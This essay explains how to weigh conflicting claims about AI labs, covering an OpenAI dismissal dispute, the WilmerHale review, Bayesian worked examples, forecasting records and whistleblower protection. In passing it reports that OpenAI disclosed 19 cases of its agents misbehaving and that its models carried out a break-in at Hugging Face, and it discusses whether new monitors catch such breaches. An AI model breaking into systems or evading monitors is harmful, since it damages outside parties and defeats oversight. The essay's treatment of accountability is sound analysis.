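The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both accept that OpenAI brought METR in and that the researchers dealt with outsiders as part of their work. Both want outside evaluators to have continued access. A research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations in an internal memo. Balesni's side also accepts that he sent material outside the company, since the letter describes him removing sensitive details first. The two sides disagree about whether he removed enough and whether he had permission.

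The tests for company replies also apply to the researchers' statements. "We were not the source of the leak" is a specific denial that OpenAI's records could refute. Saying that they don't *believe* they went outside their jobs' mandates is a weaker denial. Their defence that they kept to the norms of the time is also weaker, because a person can follow everyone's habits and still break a written rule. According to the letter itself, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, which makes it doubtful that there were "clear policies" but also makes an honest breach more likely.

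Balesni's claim that he lost his job for putting safety before the company's interests is a claim about OpenAI's motive. He invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it wouldn't, saying the dismissals were a pretext. But a company's lawyers would probably advise against putting its reasons in writing even if the reasons were good.

| Open question | Documents | Would favour OpenAI | Would favour the researchers |
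| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did anyone share confidential information? | The material they sent, beside the originals | Sensitive details left in | Only redacted or public material |
| Did a rule forbid it? | Dated policies and METR's access agreement | A clear rule older than the conduct | A vague rule, or one written afterwards |
| Had managers agreed? | Messages to managers, executives and directors | No request, or a refusal | Approval from someone with authority |
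| What did Wang do with the email access? | IT requests, access logs and her message to the executive | Repeated reading | One message, reported at once |
| Why did OpenAI choose dismissal? | The investigation file and the treatment of comparable cases | Other staff dismissed for the same conduct | Others doing the same without penalty |

The last row matters most for the charge of retaliation. Both sides could be right about the other rows if OpenAI enforced a real rule against people it found troublesome and overlooked the same conduct in others. At least one of the three probably broke some written policy, given how much sensitive material they handled while the rules were changing. Such a breach would leave the company's motive almost as uncertain as before.

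On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. According to Constantin, they asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to oversight bodies. As of early December, none of the documents in the table appears to be public.

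### Equity, rival companies and lawsuits

Everyone in that dispute has something at stake. OpenAI could face legal claims and trouble recruiting, the researchers need to clear their names to keep working in a small field, and the lawmakers belong to a party that wanted to look tough on AI companies. METR, which declined to comment on the dismissals, depends on labs for access, so its silence supports neither side.

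A financial interest, like a grievance, makes a speaker's claim weaker evidence by moving its likelihood ratio towards 1. Even if the speaker would make the same accusation whatever the facts were, the accusation is still as probable as it was before they spoke. An outsider would therefore be wrong to conclude that a claim is false because a rival made it.

How much to discount a statement also depends on whether it favours the company. Joshua Achiam was still an OpenAI employee with a lot of equity when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. A win for Musk could have reduced the value of that equity, so anything Achiam said in OpenAI's favour deserved less weight, and anything he conceded deserved more. By October he had left and was endorsing the core of Robinson's criticism. If he had kept his shares, as former employees usually can, he was criticising a company he partly owned, which makes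 his later view more persuasive than praise from him at the trial would have been. However, leaving a company can also make people view it less favourably.

Executives who left to found competitors have the opposite interest. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells itself partly on being more careful than OpenAI, so his claim that OpenAI's leaders were untrustworthy also promotes his company. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI for researchers. Sutskever's interests are more mixed. He started Safe Superintelligence but said in a deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so harsh testimony could have helped his company and hurt his investment. Outsiders can't tell which interest mattered more to him, and the two may roughly cancel out.

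Amodei's and Murati's accounts deserve the most weight when they describe an event on a specific date and the least when they compare companies. Although Murati is a competitor, her testimony that Kwon contradicted Altman about a safety review is useful because Kwon could dispute it.

Musk had the most obvious interest, as both a litigant and the owner of a rival lab. But his lawyers also had strong reasons to find the worst safety lapses they could, and the power to demand documents. Yet the main example Campbell gave in court was the low-risk Indian test. This is mild evidence that nothing much worse happened in the period the case covered. We can infer little from it about 2026, when OpenAI's agents were far more capable.

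### The WilmerHale review

Companies facing serious accusations often hire a law firm to investigate. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then reinstated him, a committee of the new board hired WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI summarised the results on March 8, 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI released the summary.

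The review wasn't a simple whitewash. It found that the old directors had the right to dismiss Altman, which a firm that wanted only to please him could have denied. The reported number of interviews and documents also suggests real work, and witnesses could have contradicted those figures if they were false.

WilmerHale's finding on safety, however, is much less reassuring than it sounds. The firm was explaining why the old board acted, and its answer doesn't refute Toner's accusations. Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either, so the board's loss of trust can't be cleanly separated from safety.

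Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who made up the committee that commissioned the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and they had good reasons to want the matter closed. The review produced no written report, so outsiders have only the company's summary and can't see how the lawyers weighed conflicting testimony. The review should therefore count as a careful company statement, which is much weaker evidence than an independent finding. The lack of a written report isn't proof of a cover-up, since law firms sometimes avoid them for fear that an opponent will obtain them in a lawsuit.

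The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was better in this respect, despite its limited data, because METR and Redwood published a detailed report that other researchers could criticise. OpenAI's "thorough investigation" of Korbak, Wang and Balesni has so far given outsiders less information than WilmerHale's did. The public doesn't know who conducted OpenAI's investigation or how many people they interviewed.

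### OpenAI's disclosure of 19 incidents

Companies also make statements against their own interest. Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. These admissions brought it angry letters from Congress and months of bad press. A company has little apparent reason to invent such incidents, so the 19 events almost certainly happened roughly as OpenAI described.

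Confidence that the events happened shouldn't extend to everything about how companies disclosed them. Most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months late. Some admissions are also weaker evidence of candor than they seem. Blumenthal points out that reports of the Hugging Face break-in were already public when OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. A company that expects investigators to identify it anyway loses little by confessing first. Disclosures are most convincing when nobody outside the company was likely to discover what happened.

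The number 19 is also a poor measure of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because any raw count of incidents depends partly on how hard the lab searched for them. Ranking labs by such counts would penalize the one that searched hardest and give the others a reason to stop searching.

Companies' admissions usually come with reassurances, which need to be checked separately. Constantin reports that on the day of the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face breach and its new monitors had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That claim is specific and may be true, but the engineers already knew what the breach looked like when they ran the replay, and a monitor that raises alarms constantly would also have flagged it. To learn whether the new system works, outsiders would need to know how often it flags harmless activity and whether it catches break-ins that its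 designers haven't seen.

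## Turning conflicting accounts into a probability

A former employee accuses a lab of something, the lab denies it, and a few other people take sides. An outsider who has to act on the dispute can still put a rough probability on the accusation, in five steps:

1. Split the account into claims and take one at a time, beginning with a claim that records could settle.
2. Choose a starting probability, and note whether it already assumes that someone complained.
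3. For each new piece of evidence, estimate the likelihood ratio and apply Bayes' rule.
4. Ask where each source got the information, and count people who repeat each other as roughly one source.
5. Change the guesses and see how far the answer moves.

### A model that shipped too early

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A former researcher says that a lab released a model before finishing a safety test that its own rules required. Before anyone complained, an outsider had guessed that this happens in 30 percent of launches, or odds of 3 to 7.

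The researcher gives their name and says they saw the unfinished test themselves. Suppose someone in this position would make the accusation 10 percent of the time if it were true, since most people who see a broken rule keep quiet, and 2 percent of the time if it were false, through a misunderstanding, a bad memory or a lie. They are then five times as likely to make the accusation if it is true, which raises the odds that it is true to 15 to 7, a probability of 68 percent. Only the ratio of the two percentages affects the result, so it doesn't matter that both are small.

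The lab then replies that it takes safety seriously. If it answers almost every criticism this way, it might do so 80 percent of the time when the accusation is true and 95 percent when it is false, so this general denial lowers the probability only to 64 percent.

Now suppose that the lab usually answers detailed charges in detail, and it says staff finished the test two days before the release. If it would make such a specific denial 20 percent of the time when the accusation is true and 70 percent of the time when it is false, the probability that the accusation is true falls to 38 percent. If the lab had said only that it takes safety seriously, the probability would have risen to 85 percent, because it would fail to give a specific denial 80 percent of the time when the accusation is true and only 30 percent of the time when it is false. The effect of a bland statement therefore depends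 on how the lab usually responds, and the same statement can slightly favor one company but count heavily against another.

More evidence arrives over the following weeks. The last two columns follow the two versions of the lab.

| Evidence | Likely if true | Likely if false | Ratio | After a general denial | After a specific denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | | | | 30% | 30% |
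| Named first-hand account | 10% | 2% | 5 | 68% | 68% |
| General denial | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 64% | |
| Specific denial | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | | 38% |
| Colleague repeats the account | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 68% | 42% |
| Independent witness | 10% | 2% | 5 | 92% | 79% |
| Release checklist | 20% | 1% | 20 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The colleague heard the story from the researcher. A colleague who knew it was wrong might have refused to repeat it, so the likelihood ratio is a little above 1. Someone who mistook the colleague for a second eyewitness and used a ratio of 5 would have raised the probability from 38 to 75 percent.

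The independent witness is an engineer who ran the computers used for the test and has never spoken to the researcher. The document is the lab's release checklist, which shows the test as required but unfinished on launch day. The 1 percent allows for a forged or outdated checklist.

The specific denial lowered the estimate by 30 points before the checklist appeared, but it changes the estimate by less than one point afterward. At that stage, the tone of the lab's statement is no longer worth arguing about.

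### Counting the report twice

The 30 percent in the example applies to launches, whereas the substantiation rates that hotlines and regulators publish apply to complaints. The two are easy to confuse, and doing so causes a large error.

In 1,000 launches like the one in the example, the lab would release the model too early in 300. Ten percent of those 300 launches would lead to an accusation, as would 2 percent of the other 700, giving 30 correct accusations and 14 false ones. An investigator who could establish the truth about all 44 would publish a substantiation rate of 68 percent. This matches the figure in the table because the rate already takes the accusation into account. Multiplying the odds for that rate by the account's ratio of 5 would count the accusation twice and raise the probability to 91 percent.

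The starting estimate of 40 percent for a specific claim by a named former employee is also a rate among complaints, so multiplying its odds by 5, which gives 77 percent, would be the same mistake. That rate probably already reflects routine denials too, since many of the employers in those cases will have denied the charge.

Features that set one accusation apart from the average can still change the probability that it is true. If half of all true accusations gave an exact date and only a quarter of false ones did, an exact date would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise a probability of 40 percent to 57 percent.

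Readers can also check the two routes against each other. Getting from 30 percent to 40 percent takes a ratio of only about 1.6, so using a ratio of 5 means assuming that this researcher is a much better guide than the average complainant. That may be right for a named eyewitness, and investigators also fail to confirm some true complaints. But someone who gets 68 percent one way and 40 percent the other should recheck the guesses before trusting either figure.

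### Comparing rival explanations

Political scientists have a similar problem when they use interviews and archives to explain a single event, such as a parliament passing a law. They call this method *process tracing*. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, show how to do it with Bayes' rule.

They advise comparing a claim with specific alternatives, because "the claim is false" can cover almost anything. In their example, police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the alternative is the suspect's bitter former spouse, who could have planted the glove.

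Their real case is a Chilean tax reform of 2005, in which the right-wing opposition agreed to end a tax break for the rich. Fairfield argued that it agreed because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered ending the tax break several times before but had always given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony to be 1,000 times as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under the theory that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, since the institutions had been the same in the earlier years. But they judged it only about twice as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under a third theory, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, so it did little to rule that theory out.

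The invented launch has at least three possible explanations: the lab broke its rule, a test was unfinished but the rule didn't apply to this release, or staff had finished every test. Suppose their starting probabilities are 30, 20 and 50 percent, and the researcher would make the accusation 10, 4 and 1.2 percent of the time, respectively. (Weighted by their starting probabilities, the last two rates average to the earlier 2 percent.) After the accusation, the probabilities are 68, 18 and 14 percent. If the researcher is wrong, the most likely reason is therefore a misunderstanding about the rule.

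This changes which documents are worth looking for. A leaked log showing only that the test was unfinished could rule out the third explanation, but it would fit the first two equally well. Together, the account and that log could not raise the probability of a broken rule above 79 percent, even if the log were certain to be genuine. The release checklist is better evidence because it also shows that the test was required.

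Fairfield and Charman also insist on writing the evidence down as "this source said that the test was unfinished", not "the test was unfinished", which assumes the point in dispute. Including the source makes the reader ask why this person would say it under each explanation.

The order of the evidence should not affect the final probability. If the checklist had leaked before the researcher spoke, the last line of the table would be the same. Someone who gets a different figure by taking the evidence in a different order has made a mistake, most likely by letting an early impression affect how they judged later evidence.

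### When two witnesses count as one

In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a detailed mathematical treatment of how far to believe the testimony of several sources, depending on whether the sources are independent, how reliable they are and how plausible their reports are. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2010) explains one of the results with a police line-up in which several witnesses all pick person number 1.

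In this simplified example with invented figures, each witness has a 50% chance of having seen the culprit and otherwise points at someone at random. The table shows the probability that suspect 1 did it.

| People in the line-up | One witness picks number 1 | Two independent witnesses pick number 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 75% | 90% |
| 100 | 51% | 99% |

If one witness picks number 1, a line-up of 100 leaves more doubt than a line-up of two, because number 1 was less likely to be the culprit to begin with. If two witnesses both pick number 1, the line-up of 100 leaves less doubt, because two people who are guessing will agree on one of 100 faces only one time in 100, but on one of two faces half the time. The chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

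If two former researchers both say "the testing was rushed", the second account adds little to the first, because mistaken critics would often choose the same words. The second account adds a great deal if they separately say that the test stopped after 4,100 of its 6,000 questions. But if they had been in the same group chat, the matching number would mostly be evidence that they had talked.

Outsiders often don't know whether two witnesses have compared notes. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineer in the example had talked to the researcher. If they had talked, the engineer would be as likely as the colleague to repeat the story, 30 percent of the time if it was true and 25 percent if it was false. If they hadn't, the engineer would report it 10 percent of the time if it was true and 2 percent if it was false. The averages are 20 percent for a true story and 13.5 percent for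 a false one, a ratio of about 1.5.

So a 50 percent chance that the two witnesses had been in contact removes most of the second account's value as evidence. People who have heard a story are far more likely to tell it than people who would have to discover it themselves, so when a second witness comes forward, contact is the more likely reason. If a reporter can establish that the two never spoke, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 5, which is more useful than another quotation from either of them.

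Witnesses can also share an error without meeting. Two engineers who read the same dashboard will both give the wrong time for an event if the dashboard's clock is wrong. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a story in December that a newspaper printed in May. The informant may have read the article, although the interview can't have influenced it. In the Chilean case, they treated interviews with a finance ministry official and the former president as one piece of evidence, because the two had surely discussed the reform and would give similar explanations whatever the truth was.

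Agreement between reports adds no evidence if each report is worthless on its own. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses several proofs that, under certain conditions, agreement between independent reports can't make a claim more probable. People usually take these proofs to mean that each report must carry some weight alone before agreement adds any. Poston's paper is about the limits of these proofs, but the arithmetic for rumours is simple. If a hundred posts each have a likelihood ratio of 1, multiplying those ratios together still gives 1.

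### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence services have an older method that uses no probabilities. Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed the *Admiralty code* during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information, and should choose the two independently. According to *Admiralty Scale*, the letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability, and a 6 means that nobody can judge whether the information is true.

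Rating the source separately from the claim is useful in arguments about AI labs, where people infer "it happened" from "she is honest". A report rated A4 is a doubtful claim from a reliable person, while a D1 is a claim from an unreliable person that other sources have confirmed.

The letter grades work less well for people who speak out once. A new source has no record and gets an F, as would most former lab staff. A company's spokesperson has a long record, mostly of routine statements that nobody had reason to falsify, and might get a B. That B is little help in judging the rare statement that the company badly wants people to believe. Fairfield and Charman object to fixed reliability grades for a similar reason. How far to trust a source depends on what the source said and what it would have wanted to say if each explanation were true.

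Analysts don't apply the code very consistently. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that people mostly gave matching letters and numbers, such as A1, B2 or C3, so the number added little to the letter. In 1975, Samet gave US army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains were also asked separately to put a probability on each grade. In a third of cases, a captain's probabilities contradicted his earlier choice or didn't favor either camp.

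A small change in a question's wording can also reverse a judgement. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts compared E1 reports (an unreliable source, but confirmed information) with A5 reports (a reliable source, but improbable information). They rated the E1 reports as more likely to be accurate but the A5 reports as more trustworthy, although both questions were about the information, not the source. An official who asks staff whether a whistleblower's account is "trustworthy" may therefore mostly learn what they think of the whistleblower.

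Researchers still disagree about whether analysts are less consistent when the two grades conflict. Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts gave more consistent answers when the grades matched. In the experiment with 74 analysts, which measured consistency differently, answers were least consistent when the grades matched.

### Do invented numbers give false precision?

Nobody has measured how often researchers falsely accuse a lab of skipping a test, so the 2 percent in the example is a guess. A critic could object that multiplying guesses only makes them look scientific.

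Fairfield and Charman accept much of this. They warn that numbers can hide the vagueness of ordinary words behind "false precision". Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They also found that a day or two of workshops wasn't enough to teach the method, and that students' reasoning could get worse before it got better. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a later reply to critics, is more optimistic about the method's benefits.

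The best protection is to vary the guesses and publish the range of results. This table shows the probability that the hypothetical accusation is true, given the named account and the specific denial, for different starting probabilities and different opinions of the researcher.

| Starting probability | Account has a ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 9% | 20% | 34% |
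| 30% | 20% | 38% | 55% |
| 50% | 36% | 59% | 74% |

These guesses are all plausible, yet they give answers from 9 to 74 percent. The weight of the denial is uncertain too. If the lab would issue a false denial 40 percent of the time instead of 20, the middle figure rises from 38 to 55 percent, and Microsoft's false denial over the Indian test is a reason to take the higher rate seriously. Reporting "38 percent" for such a dispute without a range would therefore overstate what anyone knows. Adding the colleague, the engineer and the checklist narrows the range in the table to between 92 and 99.7 percent.

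The statistician I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Good thought that one decibel, roughly the step from even odds to 5 to 4, was the smallest change in belief that people could reliably judge. The general denial and the colleague's story each provide less than one decibel, so an outsider could ignore both. The checklist provides 13 decibels, well short of the 30 or so for which Fairfield and Charman suggest reserving the word "decisive".

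An official who calls an account "credible but unproven" instead of giving a number has still made assumptions about how often labs break their rules and how often former staff are mistaken, but nobody can see them. Suppose one official puts the probability that the accusation is true at 20 percent and another puts it at 59. If both used a ratio of 5 for the account, they agree about the researcher and disagree about how often labs ship too early. An audit of past launches might settle that, but interviewing the researcher again won't. Fairfield and Charman expect the method to be most valuable for finding the source of a disagreement like this, and to add little when the evidence is overwhelming or very thin.

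### Do insiders forecast better?

This procedure doesn't work for a forecast such as Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction is more than 10 percent. No checklist could confirm it, and nobody can say how often an alignment researcher would give that figure if the real risk were 1 percent. The best substitute is to check how accurate insiders' earlier forecasts were.

Kokotajlo has the most famous forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing AI progress year by year. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were fully right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition,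 but the result is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo never meant as a list of firm predictions.

Kokotajlo went through the story himself with the journalist Clara Collier. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) credits him with foreseeing AI agents, the growth in revenue and the American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he expected the restrictions two years later than they came. He overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political camps, and conceded that he had basically got this wrong. The 2025 grader likewise thought his technical predictions were more accurate than his social ones.

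This record is good evidence about Kokotajlo but almost no evidence about insiders, because he wrote the scenario in 2021 and didn't join OpenAI until 2022. He told Collier that he had simply reasoned from technology already available. As with whistleblowers, fame also skews the sample, because few people would be discussing a 2021 scenario that had turned out wrong.

After leaving OpenAI, he and several co-authors published a second scenario, "AI 2027". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario he wrote after working at a lab was therefore a little too fast, whereas his 2021 story had, if anything, underestimated what AI could do. Two scenarios are too few to show that the job caused the difference.

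Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which he published after OpenAI dismissed him, also has a mixed record. A scorecard of the same name, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. *How did Leopold do* identifies AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure was $60 billion.

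Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) makes the broadest comparison, scoring 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also puts "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace.

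Expert forecasts of AI progress can be badly wrong, as they were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Correct forecasts of fast progress don't show that insiders know best, because company leaders have reasons to predict fast progress in any year, and anyone who leans that way will look right when progress is fast. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now, which was too early.

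People without inside access who followed the field closely also forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed predictions from 421 people, most of them fairly junior and recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were close on most other technical tests, but they expected three leading labs to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected public worry about technology to grow to about three times the level it reached.

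Todd's explanation of his own errors supports the same conclusion. He had expected progress to return towards an older, slower trend, and he had dismissed a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as tiny, although the score had doubled. He could have corrected both mistakes with public data. Secret knowledge probably gives lab staff some advantage in predicting the next few months, because they have already seen the next model, but much less in predicting the next several years.

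These records mostly cover what AI can do and how much money it makes. In Epoch AI's survey, the question closest to a safety forecast was whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high, and it did. Nobody has scored insiders' forecasts about whether labs' safeguards will fail, let alone about extinction. Such forecasts also depend on how governments, companies and the public respond, and Kokotajlo did worst on questions of that kind.

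A sensible way to use an insider's forecast is to average it with other informed estimates, weighting it by the person's track record. A reader who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent, and gave a quarter of the weight to an insider's estimate of 10 percent, would move to 4 percent.

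## How policymakers can check claims, and when to act before proof

If there is a 4 percent chance that a lab broke a safety rule, fining the lab would be unfair, but asking it for the relevant document would be sensible. An official should judge whether an accusation is true on the evidence alone, then also weigh the burden of each possible step and the harm it could prevent when deciding what to do. The official can therefore think an accusation is probably false and still be right to look into it. Judges already let the police search a house on weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict the owner.

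### Working out the threshold

Call the probability that a claim is true *p*, the cost of a step *C*, and the loss that the step would prevent if the claim is true *L*. The step prevents nothing if the claim is false, so on average it prevents *pL*. It is worth taking when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a former employee says that a lab is about to release a model without finishing a required safety test. The figures here are invented. If the claim is true, the release will cause $20 million of damage on average. A document request would make the lab fix the problem one time in ten, so *L* is $2 million. An inspection would make the lab fix it half the time, so *L* is $10 million. A penalty would come too late for this release but might deter $2 million of damage from later ones.

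| Step | Cost | Loss prevented if the claim is true | Threshold | Harm to an innocent lab | Threshold with fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document request | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% | $20,000 | 2% |
| Inspection | $1 million | $10 million | 10% | $1 million | 18% |
| Penalty | $400,000 | $2 million | 20% | $5 million | 77% |

The simple rule gives a threshold of 20 percent for the penalty, which can't be right. An official who fined every lab at that level of suspicion would be punishing four innocent labs for each guilty one. The rule leaves out the harm to a lab that did nothing wrong, which includes the fine, the damage to its reputation and the injustice itself. If that harm is *H*, the step is worth taking when

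*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > (*C* + *H*) ÷ (*L* + *H*)

Adding fairness hardly changes the threshold for a document request, but it almost quadruples the threshold for a penalty. How large *H* should be is a moral question. Someone who set it at $20 million would want to be 93 percent sure before fining anyone.

The starting estimate of 40 percent for a specific claim by a named former employee would justify the request and the inspection but not the penalty. The official should still begin with the request, because the documents will change the estimate. If the documents support the claim and are 20 times as likely to exist when it is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 93 percent, which is enough for the penalty. If they are equally strong evidence against the claim, the probability falls to 3 percent, and the $20,000 request has made a $1 million inspection unnecessary.

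When the possible loss is enormous, the rule can justify an expensive step at a very low probability. If a step would prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe, spending a billion dollars on it is worthwhile at a probability of 0.1 percent. Describing a big enough disaster is not enough by itself to justify a shutdown, though, because *L* is only the loss that the step itself would prevent. Closing one lab may prevent little if its rivals carry on, and could do harm if that lab was the most careful. Coxon's warning and Hubinger's estimate easily justify paying for inspectors, even for an official who thinks both men are probably wrong. Whether they justify closing a lab depends on much more disputed guesses about what would happen next.

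Officials should also carry out each step fairly. If they send the same request to every large lab on a fixed schedule, receiving one doesn't mark a company as a suspect. They should let the company answer the accusation before publishing it, partly for the sake of the managers whom a former colleague has named.

### From logs to resident inspectors

Preserving records is the least intrusive of the main ways to check a claim and costs almost nothing, so officials should order it before the company can delete anything. Dated logs and messages can settle most claims about what someone observed, including how long the training run in Robinson's essay continued after the alarm. They are weaker evidence of motive, and they fail as a check if nobody wrote anything down or if the company decides which files are relevant. A request for every alert from a particular system between two dates leaves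 the company less room to choose than a request for "documents about safety".

Confidential interviews can show what the records leave out, such as whether staff are afraid to raise concerns. An outsider can count how many are, which tests part of the claim that "the culture is broken." The interviewer should pick people from the staff list, see them separately, and ask what they saw before mentioning the accusation. Holding back one detail also helps, because a witness who supplies it can't have learned it from the interviewer. The method fails when a team is so small that managers can guess who said what, or when colleagues agreed on a story months earlier. It also raises a fairness problem, because a company can't properly answer a witness it can't identify. Confidential interviews can therefore justify an inspection, but a penalty should require further evidence.

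Sworn testimony works best for claims about who told whom what, like Murati's account of Altman and the safety review. But witnesses under oath can still forget, and a prosecutor can hardly ever disprove "I don't recall". Testimony is more useful once the questioner has the documents and can show the witness a dated message.

An outside audit can cover every launch in a year, whereas the other methods usually test a single accusation. An audit could therefore supply the missing base rate for how often labs break their own rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, argues that companies' own disclosures are not enough because developers alone don't fully understand the risks of what they build. It calls for outside evaluators with no commercial ties to the developer. Such evaluators often lack permission,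 since companies' terms of service can forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this research.

Audits fail when the company limits what the auditor sees, as OpenAI reportedly did by confining one audit to a week of data. They also fail when the rules are too vague for an auditor to show that a company broke them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. The scores measure what the companies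 promised in writing, so a company may be more careful than its score suggests.

Evaluators who work inside a company for months see the most. They can watch a launch decision as people make it, notice a test that staff quietly dropped, and stage a fake break-in to see whether the monitors catch it. They are therefore the best source on judgement claims, such as whether the safety team can stop a launch in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants for similar reasons. But evaluators may come to like their hosts or hope for a job with them, and a lab that invited them can ask them to leave. Government funding, fixed terms and a right to publish would help. Staff also need written rules on what they may tell evaluators, as the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals shows.

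For forecasts about superintelligence, the most that any of these methods can show is whether today's safeguards work on today's models.

### A study of 30 whistleblowers

Investigators usually know where to look only because an insider has told them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads such people to speak and what happens to them afterwards. Its 30 cases, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

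For each case, they typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reporting and the motives. They marked a point as unclear if the sources didn't settle it, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate is 57 to 67 percent.

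At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were insiders, and at least 77 percent first reported the problem while still working at the organisation. Half first reported it internally and half externally, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it externally. Between 43 and 57 percent suffered career harm. Only four sought anonymity, though Beri and Baker think this figure is low partly because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous.

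Beri and Baker's findings on motive are relevant to the charge that critics are merely disgruntled. Twenty-six of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive and ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. They compared several people's versions of each case to correct for whistleblowers' wish to sound principled.

Like other collections of famous cases, the study can't show how often whistleblowers are right. It also can't show whether people with grudges are wrong more often than others, because it includes only people whose reports succeeded. Its description of how people report is more useful to officials. There is a good chance that a former lab employee who comes forward told someone inside the lab first, and a dated record of that report may still exist.

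### Whom to protect, and for saying what

Bommasani and colleagues set out the main choices for a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The first is who gets protection. Covering contractors as well as employees would bring in more information, but companies might have to set up extra reporting channels for them.

Lawmakers must also decide which reports to protect. Most existing laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk, as already happens in cybersecurity. The reporting channel matters too, because a report to a board or a regulator can contain trade secrets or details useful to an attacker that nobody should post online. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement and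 non-disclosure agreements, which is a large omission given how much OpenAI's exit contracts did to keep people quiet.

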